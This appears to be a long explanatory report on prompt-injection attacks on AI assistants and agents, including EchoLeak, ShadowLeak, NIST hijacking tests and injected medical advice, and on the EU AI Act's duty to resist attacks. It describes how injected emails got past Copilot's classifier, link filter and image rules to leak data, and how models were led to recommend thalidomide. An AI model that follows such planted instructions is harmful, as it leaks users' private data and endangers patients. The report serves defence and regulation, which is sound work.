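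In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The model has learned to follow instructions but cannot reliably distinguish the recruiter's from the applicant's.

Hiding instructions in text that an assistant will process is called indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never uses the system. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the chat. An indirect injection can give the attacker more access. A customer who attacks a bank's chatbot can reach only what the bank has connected to it, while a stranger who emails a bank employee may gain access to everything that employee can open if the employee's assistant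 reads the message.

Adversarial images, such as those made by a PGD attack, make a model misread its input through pixel changes that mean nothing to a person. In a prompt injection, by contrast, the model usually reads the text correctly and then follows the instructions in it. The attacker needs only the ability to write a plausible request, without gradients or a substitute model.

The two kinds of attack overlap in models that read both images and text. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* lists images, file metadata and invisible characters among the places an attacker can hide an instruction. A digital signature on a medical scan would reveal an instruction added after the scanner signed the file. It wouldn't help with a referral letter or a web page, because the attacker may be the author.

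### What EchoLeak could take

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails and files and adding what it finds to the prompt. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal information through Copilot by sending one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the theft worked. The email sat in the employee's inbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved it. This put the attacker's instructions in the prompt alongside internal material. The instructions made the model put sensitive details into a web address in its answer, and the employee's software contacted that address to load a picture, without the employee clicking on anything.

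Any data in Copilot's context could leak this way, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. That context included whatever Copilot had collected for the conversation from any mail or file the employee had permission to read.

Copilot had three safeguards that should have stopped this. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the researchers worded theirs like ordinary business correspondence. A filter removed outside links from answers, but it missed one way of writing them. A browser rule allowed images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch content from other addresses on request. The theft was possible because none of the three separated strangers' emails from internal files.

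Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, and disclosed it on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited the flaw and users didn't need to do anything. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips some kinds of links and pictures from incoming mail, and that organisations can reportedly stop it from using outside messages in certain contexts. The second change deals with the cause, but the assistant may then miss a customer's letter that an employee is asking about.

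*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the severity of EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. EchoLeak has no known victim, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known case of attackers turning prompt injection into actual data theft from a product in use. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which researchers found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. EchoLeak was new because it needed no click, whereas the earlier attack hid data from the user's inbox in a link that the user had to click.

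A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email could make the agent visit a web address containing data from the inbox. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its own computers might not have detected the leak.

### The US government's hijacking tests

In January 2025, NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reported tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers used AgentDojo, a set of four simulated settings (office work, travel, team chat and banking) made by researchers at ETH Zurich. The agent encounters an attacker's text while working on an ordinary task, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

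The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded against this model 11% of the time. NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for it using some of the office tasks. On office tasks they had set aside, the success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about where an agent is used. AgentDojo's own results had placed this model among the most resistant, mainly because the attacks used to test it were old.

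NIST also measured five malicious tasks separately. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to downloading and running a malicious program. Running the program was among the tasks with a high success rate. Stealing the user's largest files succeeded less often but would do far more damage than sending a harmless email. An assessor should therefore ask for a separate attack success rate for each result the product must never produce.

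About a year later, more than 400 people in a public competition made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each, according to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Attacks that had beaten the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A manufacturer that tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore overestimate its resistance.

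### False medical advice

An assistant without tools can still do harm. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) had three small commercial models advise simulated patients in 12 scenarios. Some prompt injections promoted red ginseng as a treatment. Others cited invented studies to support dangerous prescriptions, such as thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy, when the drug causes severe birth defects.

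The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations with an injection (94.4%) and in 4 of 108 without one. In 75 of the conversations with an injection, they still gave it after the patient asked about safety. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts, while GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite recommended it every time.

Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario five times on each of three larger models, all from 2025. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug every time, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so four times. Five attempts per model are too few to rank the models.

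The researchers inserted the instructions into the patient's own message rather than hiding them in a document, and in the second experiment they did this by simulating malicious code in the patient's browser. Developers train models to give a user's message more weight than a retrieved page, so these rates may be higher than an indirect injection would achieve. Code that can rewrite the patient's question could also rewrite the answer on the screen without misleading any model. The study is good evidence that invented research can override a model's warnings about dangerous drugs, but weaker evidence of how often a doctored web page would do so.

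### One attempt and many

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise 99% resistance for a product that an attacker could probably defeat by sending 100 emails.

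NIST, the security firm Gray Swan and Anthropic have all measured both rates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, using the model's system card, a document in which a developer reports how it tested a new model.

| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
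|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five malicious tasks | 57% | 80% over 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% over 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% over 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% over 200 | Almost 100% |

The measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because some attacks fail against a given task no matter how often the attacker repeats them. If an attack always worked on 5% of tasks and never on the others, its success rate would be 5% whether the attacker tried once or a hundred times. Success rates could also exceed the formula's prediction, since an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than one who merely repeats the attack.

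Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. An email that hijacks one assistant in a thousand would hijack about ten if the attacker sent it to 10,000 people. A bank can slow down an attacker who repeatedly emails one employee, and may notice the failed attempts, but the assistant's supplier has to consider the risk across all its customers.

### Rates in the 2026 system cards

A model's vulnerability to attack can vary greatly between settings. In a restricted coding environment, the attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts, even without added safeguards. With the graphical interface, it succeeded within 200 attempts in 57.1% of cases, even with safeguards. A hospital that plans to let an assistant click through its records system would therefore learn little from the coding result.

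Results for agents that use a web browser improved quickly in 2026. Against Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July. In Gray Swan's more general test, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

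No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, which is a strong result but doesn't show that the problem is solved. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence). They aren't a random sample, because a serious attacker would write new attacks for Opus 5, as NIST did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one configuration, no attack on Opus 4.8 succeeded in the browser scenarios either, yet Gray Swan's attacks on that model sometimes succeeded.

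Developers report prompt injection results so differently that a buyer can hardly compare them. OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks and only one kind of use, connections to outside services. It gave a score where higher is better, while Anthropic reports how often attacks succeed, where lower is better. Anthropic tested prompt injection again for its Mythos 5.1 card of 1 September. A bank should ask for figures on the exact model and kind of use it is buying.

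### Training, filters and limited permissions

Developers train models to ignore instructions in material that the models are only meant to read. This training doesn't restrict the assistant's tools, but it can make the assistant less likely to follow a document, such as a hospital protocol, when a user wants it to.

Filters, which are separate programs that look for injected instructions or suspicious behaviour, can prevent more attacks than switching to a stronger model. In Anthropic's tests of its Chrome extension without safeguards, attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% against the stronger Opus 4.5. Improved safeguards cut these rates to 1.9% and 1.4%. The older safeguards had lowered the Opus 4.5 rate only to 7.6%.

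David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Adaptive attacks defeated most of the filters tested in *The Attacker Moves Second*. A strict filter may also block harmless messages, such as a security bulletin that quotes an attack.

Designers can instead limit what an assistant can do after it reads untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, names three conditions that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, but the assistant loses some of its uses.

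| What the designer removes | What the assistant can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Untrusted text | Summarise letters from customers or patients, or search the web |
| Private data | Answer questions about accounts, medical records or internal files |
| Ways to send data out | Send messages, open links or load outside pictures on its own |

The designer can also apply these limits task by task. David C recommends that a model have no more privileges than a text's author while it processes that text, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and another developer. An assistant would then have no access to the bank's systems while reading a stranger's email, because the stranger has none.

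### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, tries to keep more of an assistant's uses. It employs two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that does what a script tells it. Suppose a hospital clerk asks for a patient's discharge summary to go to the family doctor, whose address is in a referral letter from outside:

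1. A planning model sees the clerk's request but not the letter. It writes a short script that opens the letter, finds the doctor's address and sends the summary there.
2. The interpreter runs the script. To find the address, it gives the letter to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return the value.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. The address carries a label showing that it came from an outside letter.
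4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against the hospital's rules. If summaries may go only to doctors in the hospital's directory, it refuses to send one to an attacker's address.

An instruction in the letter can't add a step to the script, because the planning model never reads the letter. Willison proposed the two separate models in 2023, but *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that separating them protects only the plan. An attacker could still have changed the address, so CaMeL added the labels and rules to prevent this.

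CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and performs comparably on ordinary tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the design to several cooperating agents and predicts that it will reduce usefulness less as models get better at planning and writing code.

The planning model has to write the script before the letter is read, so the design suits tasks whose steps are known in advance. A clerk can't tell the assistant to follow whatever instructions an email contains, because CaMeL prevents this. Web research is also awkward when each page determines where to look next. The rules will sometimes block honest requests too, for instance when a new family doctor is not yet in the directory, and then a person has to decide.

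CaMeL does not ensure that the assistant's text is true. An instruction in the referral letter could still make the quarantined model leave an allergy out of a summary. The harm in the tests by Lee and colleagues was of this kind, since the models gave bad advice but took no action.

### Approving an assistant for a bank or hospital

Programmers eventually controlled SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that a database never treats a visitor's entry as a command. David C thinks that prompt injection may never have an equivalent remedy, because a language model doesn't inherently distinguish instructions from data. The Decoder reports that OpenAI made a similar admission the same month. The low rates in the latest system cards are consistent with this view, because they don't guarantee that attacks will fail. David C advises reducing the likelihood of attacks and the damage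 they can do, and considering not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

For a bank or hospital, the most useful assumption is that an attacker already controls the model. An assessor can then test the surrounding software by replacing the model with a simple program that tries every forbidden action, such as paying a new account or sending a record to an outside address. If the software blocks them all, no injected text can cause those actions. Unlike a measured attack success rate, this result remains valid when the supplier updates the model, as long as the permissions and the surrounding software stay the same.

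Permissions can also contain mistakes. Copilot loaded images only from approved sites, but EchoLeak got past this rule because one of those sites forwarded requests to other sites. An assessor has to trace where data can end up through every permitted route. If a person must approve payments, the approval screen should take the recipient and amount from the payment system, since a hijacked model could misstate them.

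A bank assistant that can draft a payment but not release it, or a hospital assistant that can read referrals but not send anything outside, could pass such a check. Both would still need logs of what the model read and tried to do. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of refused actions can reveal them early.

Limiting an assistant's permissions does not help when the answer itself can cause harm. For an assistant that advises patients directly, an assessor has to rely on tests of how often attacks succeed, using many attempts and attacks written for that product. If a hospital finds that rate too high, it can have a clinician check the advice, provided the clinician reads the patient's record and not only the assistant's summary of it.

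## The EU AI Act's duty to resist attacks and its draft standard

From 2 December 2027, Article 15(5) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will require companies that supply credit-scoring systems in the EU to make them resist attacks. Unlike the FDA's guidance on AI devices or the new US guidance on bank models, it is binding, and it names data poisoning and adversarial examples. But it doesn't specify a test or a numerical threshold. European standards bodies are still drafting the standard that should supply these details.

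### What Article 15(5) requires

The paragraph has three sentences. The first requires high-risk AI systems to withstand unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance. The second requires technical solutions that are "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The third concerns vulnerabilities specific to AI. Solutions for these must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" the following:

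| Term in the Act | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulates the training data | Publishes false medical articles |
| Model poisoning | Manipulates pretrained components used in training | Hides a backdoor in a network that a bank builds on |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Crafts inputs that make the model err | Alters a loan application |
| Confidentiality attacks | Extracts secrets | Copies a scoring model through its answers |
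| Model flaws | The Act gives no definition | Unclear |

A lender could meet all five parts of the duty with ordinary measures. It could prevent some attacks by rejecting applications whose income and debt ratio are inconsistent, and detect others by looking for brokers who submit many near-identical applications. It could respond by suspending automatic approval for those brokers, and resolve the problem by retraining the model. To control the damage in the meantime, it could cap the size of the loans the model may approve alone.

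"Where appropriate" gives the provider room to leave a measure out, but not to skip the question. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the sentence as requiring a separate assessment of each component it mentions, including training data, pretrained components and inputs. A lender that trains a logistic regression on its own past loans uses no pretrained component, so it could reasonably write that it needs no defence against model poisoning. (Their quotation of the verbs leaves out "resolve", so a checklist copied from it would omit repairs.)

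The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of protection, not a complete one. Nolte and colleagues argue that the law could hardly demand more, because nobody can anticipate every attack and attackers adapt to each defence. Other articles narrow the provider's freedom somewhat by requiring it to consider the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and to keep the remaining risk acceptable.

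The Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which do not include a lender's losses on bad loans. An attack that makes a model refuse everyone from one postcode therefore matters more under the Act than one that gets a few fraudsters approved, although the lender's risk department might well rank them the other way round.

### Who has to comply

The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops or commissions a system and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds a scoring model for its own use is therefore a provider. A deployer, which uses somebody else's system, must take technical and organisational measures to ensure it follows the provider's instructions.

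Only high-risk systems have to meet Article 15. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use in Annex III, and many AI medical devices are high-risk because they are regulated products under Annex I. Cars and aircraft are in a separate part of Annex I, and the EU applies the Act's requirements to them through vehicle and aviation rules instead. Face checks that only confirm a person's claimed identity are outside the biometric uses in Annex III. As a result, much of the software that laboratories test with masks and replays falls outside Article 15(5).

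Article 15(5) refers to "unauthorised third parties", so whether it covers some attacks on credit models depends on who the provider is. Suppose a bank builds its scoring system on a network from Snoogle, the hypothetical company that hides a backdoor in its work. If the bank is the provider, Snoogle is a third party and the backdoor is a case of model poisoning. If Snoogle sells the finished system under its own name, Snoogle is the provider, and Article 15(5) requires it to protect the system from others but not from its own backdoor.

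It is also hard to say when a credit applicant's behaviour counts as an attack. Raising a credit limit and reporting it truthfully is not unauthorised. An applicant who enters a false income may be exploiting the lender's failure to ask for a payslip more than any weakness in the model. A provider would still do well to test for both and record which it counts as attacks.

### Accidents and general-purpose models

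Article 15(4) contains a separate duty of robustness, which covers unintended errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 4 applies if a hospital's diagnostic model gets worse after the hospital buys a new X-ray machine, while paragraph 5 applies if somebody alters an X-ray file with PGD. Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for both, so a provider's robustness report may cover only paragraph 4.

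The Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the wording is stricter for faults because providers can mostly control them, whereas they can't control attackers. Paragraph 4, which covers errors and faults, also requires organisational measures, such as staff procedures, while paragraph 5, which covers attacks, mentions only technical solutions. This omission is odd, since a procedure for checking payslips may stop more false applications than any change to the model.

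A provider can also use a certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act to show compliance with Article 15, but only for the requirements the certificate covers. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Cybersecurity Act treats both accidents and attacks as cyber threats, while the AI Act separates them. Before relying on a certificate, a provider should find out whether anyone tested the model with adversarial examples.

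Article 55 applies to a different group, the developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. These developers have to run and document adversarial tests and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The recital that explains the cybersecurity duty mentions model theft, leaks, unauthorised releases and ways around a model's safety measures. Article 55 does not also require the models to withstand accidents such as noisy data.

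It is unclear whether "adequate" protection is a lower standard than "appropriate" protection. It might be lower because a general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer can't assess the risks of each. But Nolte and colleagues note that the German, French, Spanish and Italian versions of the Act each use one word for both, which suggests that the legislators intended no difference.

Both duties can apply to one product. If a lender builds a scoring system on a large language model, the model's developer is responsible for the model under Article 55 and the lender for the whole system under Article 15. The lender can't meet its duty just by handing over the developer's system card, because the developer has never tested the lender's filters, permissions or data.

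### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation is dated 8 July, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July as the day it took effect.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
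| Article 55 and the other duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 15 for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 111(2) also exempts a system from the high-risk duties if it was on the market before the relevant date, unless its design later changes significantly. The amendment clarifies who benefits from this grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A scoring model that goes into service in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for some time without meeting Article 15(5). Lenders often retrain their models, so they will want to know whether retraining counts as a significant change.

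The missing standards were one reason for the delay. The Commission asked for standards by April 2025 and then by August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both deadlines, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026).

### What is public about the draft standard

Following a harmonised standard is voluntary but gives a presumption of compliance. The standard for Article 15(5) will be EN 18282. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, sent out a draft, prEN 18282, for comment in May 2026.

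The introduction, scope and many of the definitions are free to read in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The introduction contains four principles:

1. The standard applies to high-risk AI systems, and providers of other systems may also use it.
2. It deals with security risks specific to AI. It does not replace ordinary cybersecurity, or other duties such as data governance and human oversight.
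3. Techniques are still developing and are not equally mature for every kind of system. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation.
4. Nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks. The measures aim at appropriate resilience and do not guarantee protection against every attack.

The fourth principle reflects the evidence fairly, since many published defences have failed. The third is sensible for models such as tree-based credit models, which researchers have studied less than image classifiers. But it needs the closest scrutiny because it also lets a provider replace a demanding test with an easier one. Whether that matters depends on how critically someone reads the provider's justification.

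The draft standard's definitions settle some questions that the Act leaves open. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, which would leave out a sticker on a road sign or a forged tumour. But its definition of model evasion covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on certain inputs, so a provider can't exclude an attack merely because the change to the input is large.

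The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, neither of which Article 15(5) mentions by name. It extends the definition of data poisoning to material that a system retrieves during use, such as documents in a knowledge base. Both additions matter for assistants like those attacked with hidden instructions.

The detailed clauses are not public. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the contents pages of the German edition, shows what they deal with:

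| Subject | Headings |
|---|---|
| Measures | Prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control, for each of the five items in Article 15(5) |
| Generative AI | Threats related to generative AI models |
| Poisoning | Poisoning resistance testing |
| Evasion | Identification of relevant attacks; test design and execution; attacker knowledge assumptions |
| Other tests | Confidentiality; model or algorithm exploitation; composite and red-team testing |
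| Passing and repeating | Acceptance criteria; life cycle triggers |

These are the right subjects. According to its scope, the draft standard provides "objective criteria" for judging whether a solution is good enough, but the headings do not show whether any of them are numerical.

### Where the draft stands in December 2026

prEN 18282 is still a draft, and its cover warns readers not to refer to it as a European Standard. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal, lists it as under development. So far only one harmonised standard supports the Act's high-risk requirements. This is EN 18286, on quality management, which the Commission cited in the Official Journal in October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. A provider that follows prEN 18282 today gets useful structure but no presumption of compliance.

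The last steps before publication may be quick. Standards normally go through a round of comments, called the enquiry, and then a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure under which the bodies skip the vote if the enquiry is positive, and the committee addresses the comments in the next version. If this happens with prEN 18282, the standard could be published with a gap that a security researcher had already found in the May draft.

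Outsiders also have little insight into how the AI standards are developed. On 27 November, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Other standards and outside audits

Two other documents cover similar ground. ETSI EN 304 223, from the European telecommunications standards body, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, but it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act. ISO/IEC 27090 gives international guidance on security threats to AI systems. It was still a draft in May, when prEN 18282 took its definition of data poisoning from it. A supplier that advertises compliance with either may well have a secure product, but the buyer gets no legal presumption that it meets Article 15(5).

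The United States is relying on a voluntary commitment to outside audits. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitment is closer to Article 55 than to Article 15, because these companies are mostly developers of large models, not lenders or device makers. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start without a common standard. For credit scoring, the EU is writing its standard first but will not require an outside auditor.

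### The case against vague duties

Nolte and colleagues object to several terms that the Act leaves undefined. "Model flaws" is the least clear, because machine learning researchers have no established concept of a model flaw. Software engineers use "flaw" for a programming error, but the other attacks the Act lists work against models that function as designed. Nolte and colleagues propose reading "model flaws" as any flaws that let an attacker exploit a vulnerability specific to AI.

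To identify which vulnerabilities are specific to AI, they suggest imagining that the model is replaced with fixed rules written by people and checking whether the vulnerability disappears. A false income would deceive a hand-written scorecard as easily as a neural network, so that vulnerability is not specific to AI. A combination of small changes that flips the neural network's decision but not the scorecard's would be. EchoLeak, the theft of data through Microsoft's Copilot, involved both kinds. The assistant followed instructions in an email, which fixed rules would not have done, but the approved web service that forwarded the data was an ordinary security hole.

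They also warn that the Act regulates whole systems, while researchers mostly test models. The tests on cars showed that this mismatch is a problem, but the Act's focus on whole systems can also help a provider. For example, a lender may rely on payslip checks or human review as part of its defence, provided it tests the whole system with those checks in place.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, also criticise the robustness duty because the Act gives no metrics or thresholds and the planned standards are mostly general, meant for every sector. They argue that assessing robustness requires first stating which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which disturbances. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

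Their best evidence is a pair of studies of medical image classifiers. Researchers tested a classifier for kidney cancer with six attacks, each at three strengths. Others trained a classifier for signs of tuberculosis on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American X-rays. Both teams measured the loss in AUC, but only the first test involves an attacker. Even a standard written only for medical images would have to specify when each test is necessary.

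Both papers appeared before prEN 18282, so neither is a criticism of the draft. The draft does address one complaint, because its scope includes organisational as well as technical solutions.

### Would fixed thresholds be better?

The law or the standard could address this by setting numbers. The main objection is that the numbers would soon be out of date and would suit few systems, and the critics themselves agree with much of it. Tamponi and colleagues accept that the right threshold depends on the setting, with less tolerance in clinical decisions, and warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. Nolte and colleagues say that standards struggle to keep up with technology.

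The history of image classifiers supports the argument against a fixed minimum. A minimum based on the best CIFAR-10 model of 2020 would have been nearly impossible to meet at first and unambitious four years later. It would also have been useless for credit models, because its limit of 8 grey levels on changes to each pixel has no equivalent in a loan application.

This is a good argument against setting one numerical limit for every AI system, but a much weaker one against setting limits for a single type of product. The FIDO Alliance set limits for attacks on face checks and has tightened them since 2018. It could do this because laboratories can run much the same test on every product.

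Tamponi and colleagues propose combining general standards, which would set shared principles and terms, with more detailed standards for each field. An online repository would collect recommended tests, and providers could add new methods between official updates. The proposal is sensible, but standards bodies that missed two deadlines for the general standards are unlikely to produce a dozen specialised ones quickly. Providers also have a reason to recommend tests that their own products pass, so someone independent would have to review the entries.

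Even without setting any threshold, a general standard could fix how providers report their results, as ISO/IEC 30107-3 does for liveness detection.

### One pixel and the question of liability

If providers choose their own tests, courts and regulators will eventually have to decide which attacks a provider should have tested. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) discusses this question for an extreme case, in which the attacker may change only one pixel, but to any colour. Most attackers find the pixel and its colour with an evolutionary search, much like the genetic algorithm used on loan applications.

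Most of the 32 studies in the review used small images, in which one pixel is a relatively large part of the picture, and fed the altered file directly to the model. A camera adds noise and blur, which can easily erase such a small change, and simple compression or resizing often does the same.

Morshed and colleagues nevertheless want mandatory attack tests for high-risk systems in healthcare, cars and critical infrastructure, with a written record of the results. They would also require providers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and would protect researchers who disclose vulnerabilities responsibly. Companies would be liable if they had tested too little or failed to act on what they found, but not merely because a model is vulnerable to a theoretical digital attack that poses no credible real-world threat.

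They separate the two by matching the tests to where the system is used. A cloud service that reads medical scans receives files, so it should be tested against changes to those files. A system with a camera should also be tested against attacks that work through the camera. Article 15(5) allows the same distinction because it requires protection to suit "the relevant circumstances".

The rule is fair to providers, but what counts as theoretical can change quickly. The stop-sign stickers, for example, appeared in the same year that other researchers dismissed physical attacks on moving cars. A provider that excludes an attack as unrealistic should record the date and the reason, and reconsider the decision when someone demonstrates the attack outside the laboratory.

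The distinction matters little for credit scoring, because applicants type their data into a form themselves and could carry out any digital attack that follows the form's rules.

### An illustrative test file for a credit-scoring system

Suppose a lender in the EU receives 50,000 online applications a year. It scores them with a small neural network that it fine-tuned from another company's pretrained network. Based on past records, 10,000 of the applicants would probably default, and the model rejects 7,500 of those. A default costs €6,000 on average. These figures and the test file that follows are invented. A dagger (†) marks each number that the law leaves to the provider.

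The file first describes the circumstances in which the model is used. Applicants fill in six of the model's 28 fields, and the lender calculates the others or gets them from a credit bureau. The model may approve loans of up to €15,000† without human review, and each person may apply three† times a year. The lender also runs a simple logistic regression to check the network.

Next come the attackers, with a test and a limit for each:

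| Attacker | Knowledge and means | Test | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with a stolen copy of the model | All the weights; can change the six fields, with income rising by up to 20%† | A search adapted to this model that keeps the fields consistent, on 1,000† past loans that defaulted and that the model refuses | At most 5%† become approvals |
| Broker | Sees only decisions; can send 500† applications | A genetic search on the same loans | At most 2%† become approvals |
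| Employee who wants certain people approved | Can alter 100† training records | Retrain with a planted trigger | Approvals with the trigger rise by at most 2 points† |
| Employee who wants a postcode refused | Can alter 100† training records | Retrain with false defaults from that postcode | Refusals of good borrowers there rise by at most 1 point† |
| Supplier of the pretrained network | May have hidden a backdoor | Replace the network's score with false ones in 300† applications | Every† application goes to a person if the two models' scores differ by more than 15 points† |

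Testers can run the last test without knowing about the backdoor. It checks the software around the model, as Wong and colleagues did when they gave their simulated cars a fixed wrong steering angle. People who did not build the system run all five tests, and they keep a record of the attacks that failed.

Suppose the first attack turns 30 of the 1,000 refusals, or 3%, into approvals. Because this is a sample, the true rate could be somewhat higher. The lender has decided to compare the upper end of the estimate, at 95%† confidence, with its limit. The upper end is about 4%, so the model passes.

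The lender then works out the remaining risk. If every applicant who would default had a copy of the model and used this attack, 3% of 7,500 refusals would become approvals. That would add 225 bad loans a year and cost the lender €1.35 million. If only one in a hundred† tried it, the lender would lose about €13,500. The attack test doesn't measure how many applicants would try the attack.

Because the Act protects people rather than profits, the file must also limit the harm done by the defences. Adversarial training, for example, might make the model refuse good borrowers more often. The lender allows the refusal rate for good borrowers to rise by at most 1 percentage point† overall and 2 points† in any group of at least 500† applicants.

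The tests do not cover some risks. A backdoor could still get borderline applications approved without making the two scores differ by 15 points. An applicant can also look safer by raising a credit limit and reporting it truthfully. The lender lists both risks, explains why it accepts them, and names the manager who made that decision.

The file ends with a list of the events that require a new test: retraining, a new input field, a new version of the supplier's network, or a published attack that works on a similar model. The lender also retests if defaults on loans from any one broker exceed the forecast by 25%†, and in any case every 12† months. Such triggers are one way to meet the Act's requirement for consistent performance throughout a system's life.

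Every pass or fail in this file depends on a number the lender chose. A competitor could set the first limit at 20% and pass a much weaker model. The state of the art constrains such choices somewhat. In *TabularBench*, adversarial training made one credit model far more resistant without reducing its ordinary accuracy. A lender using the same kind of model would struggle to justify omitting that defence.

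But nobody outside the company has to read the justification before the system goes into use. For credit scoring, the Act lets providers do the conformity assessment themselves, and the supervisor can ask for the file later. A supervisor who asks for it should look first at the reasons given for the numbers with daggers.

Checklists are a poor substitute for that. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) turns the Act's requirements into checks that an assessor can carry out. Its only check for resistance to attacks is whether the provider has done adversarial testing to uncover vulnerabilities. The lender, with a limit of 5%, and its competitor, with a limit of 20%, would both pass.
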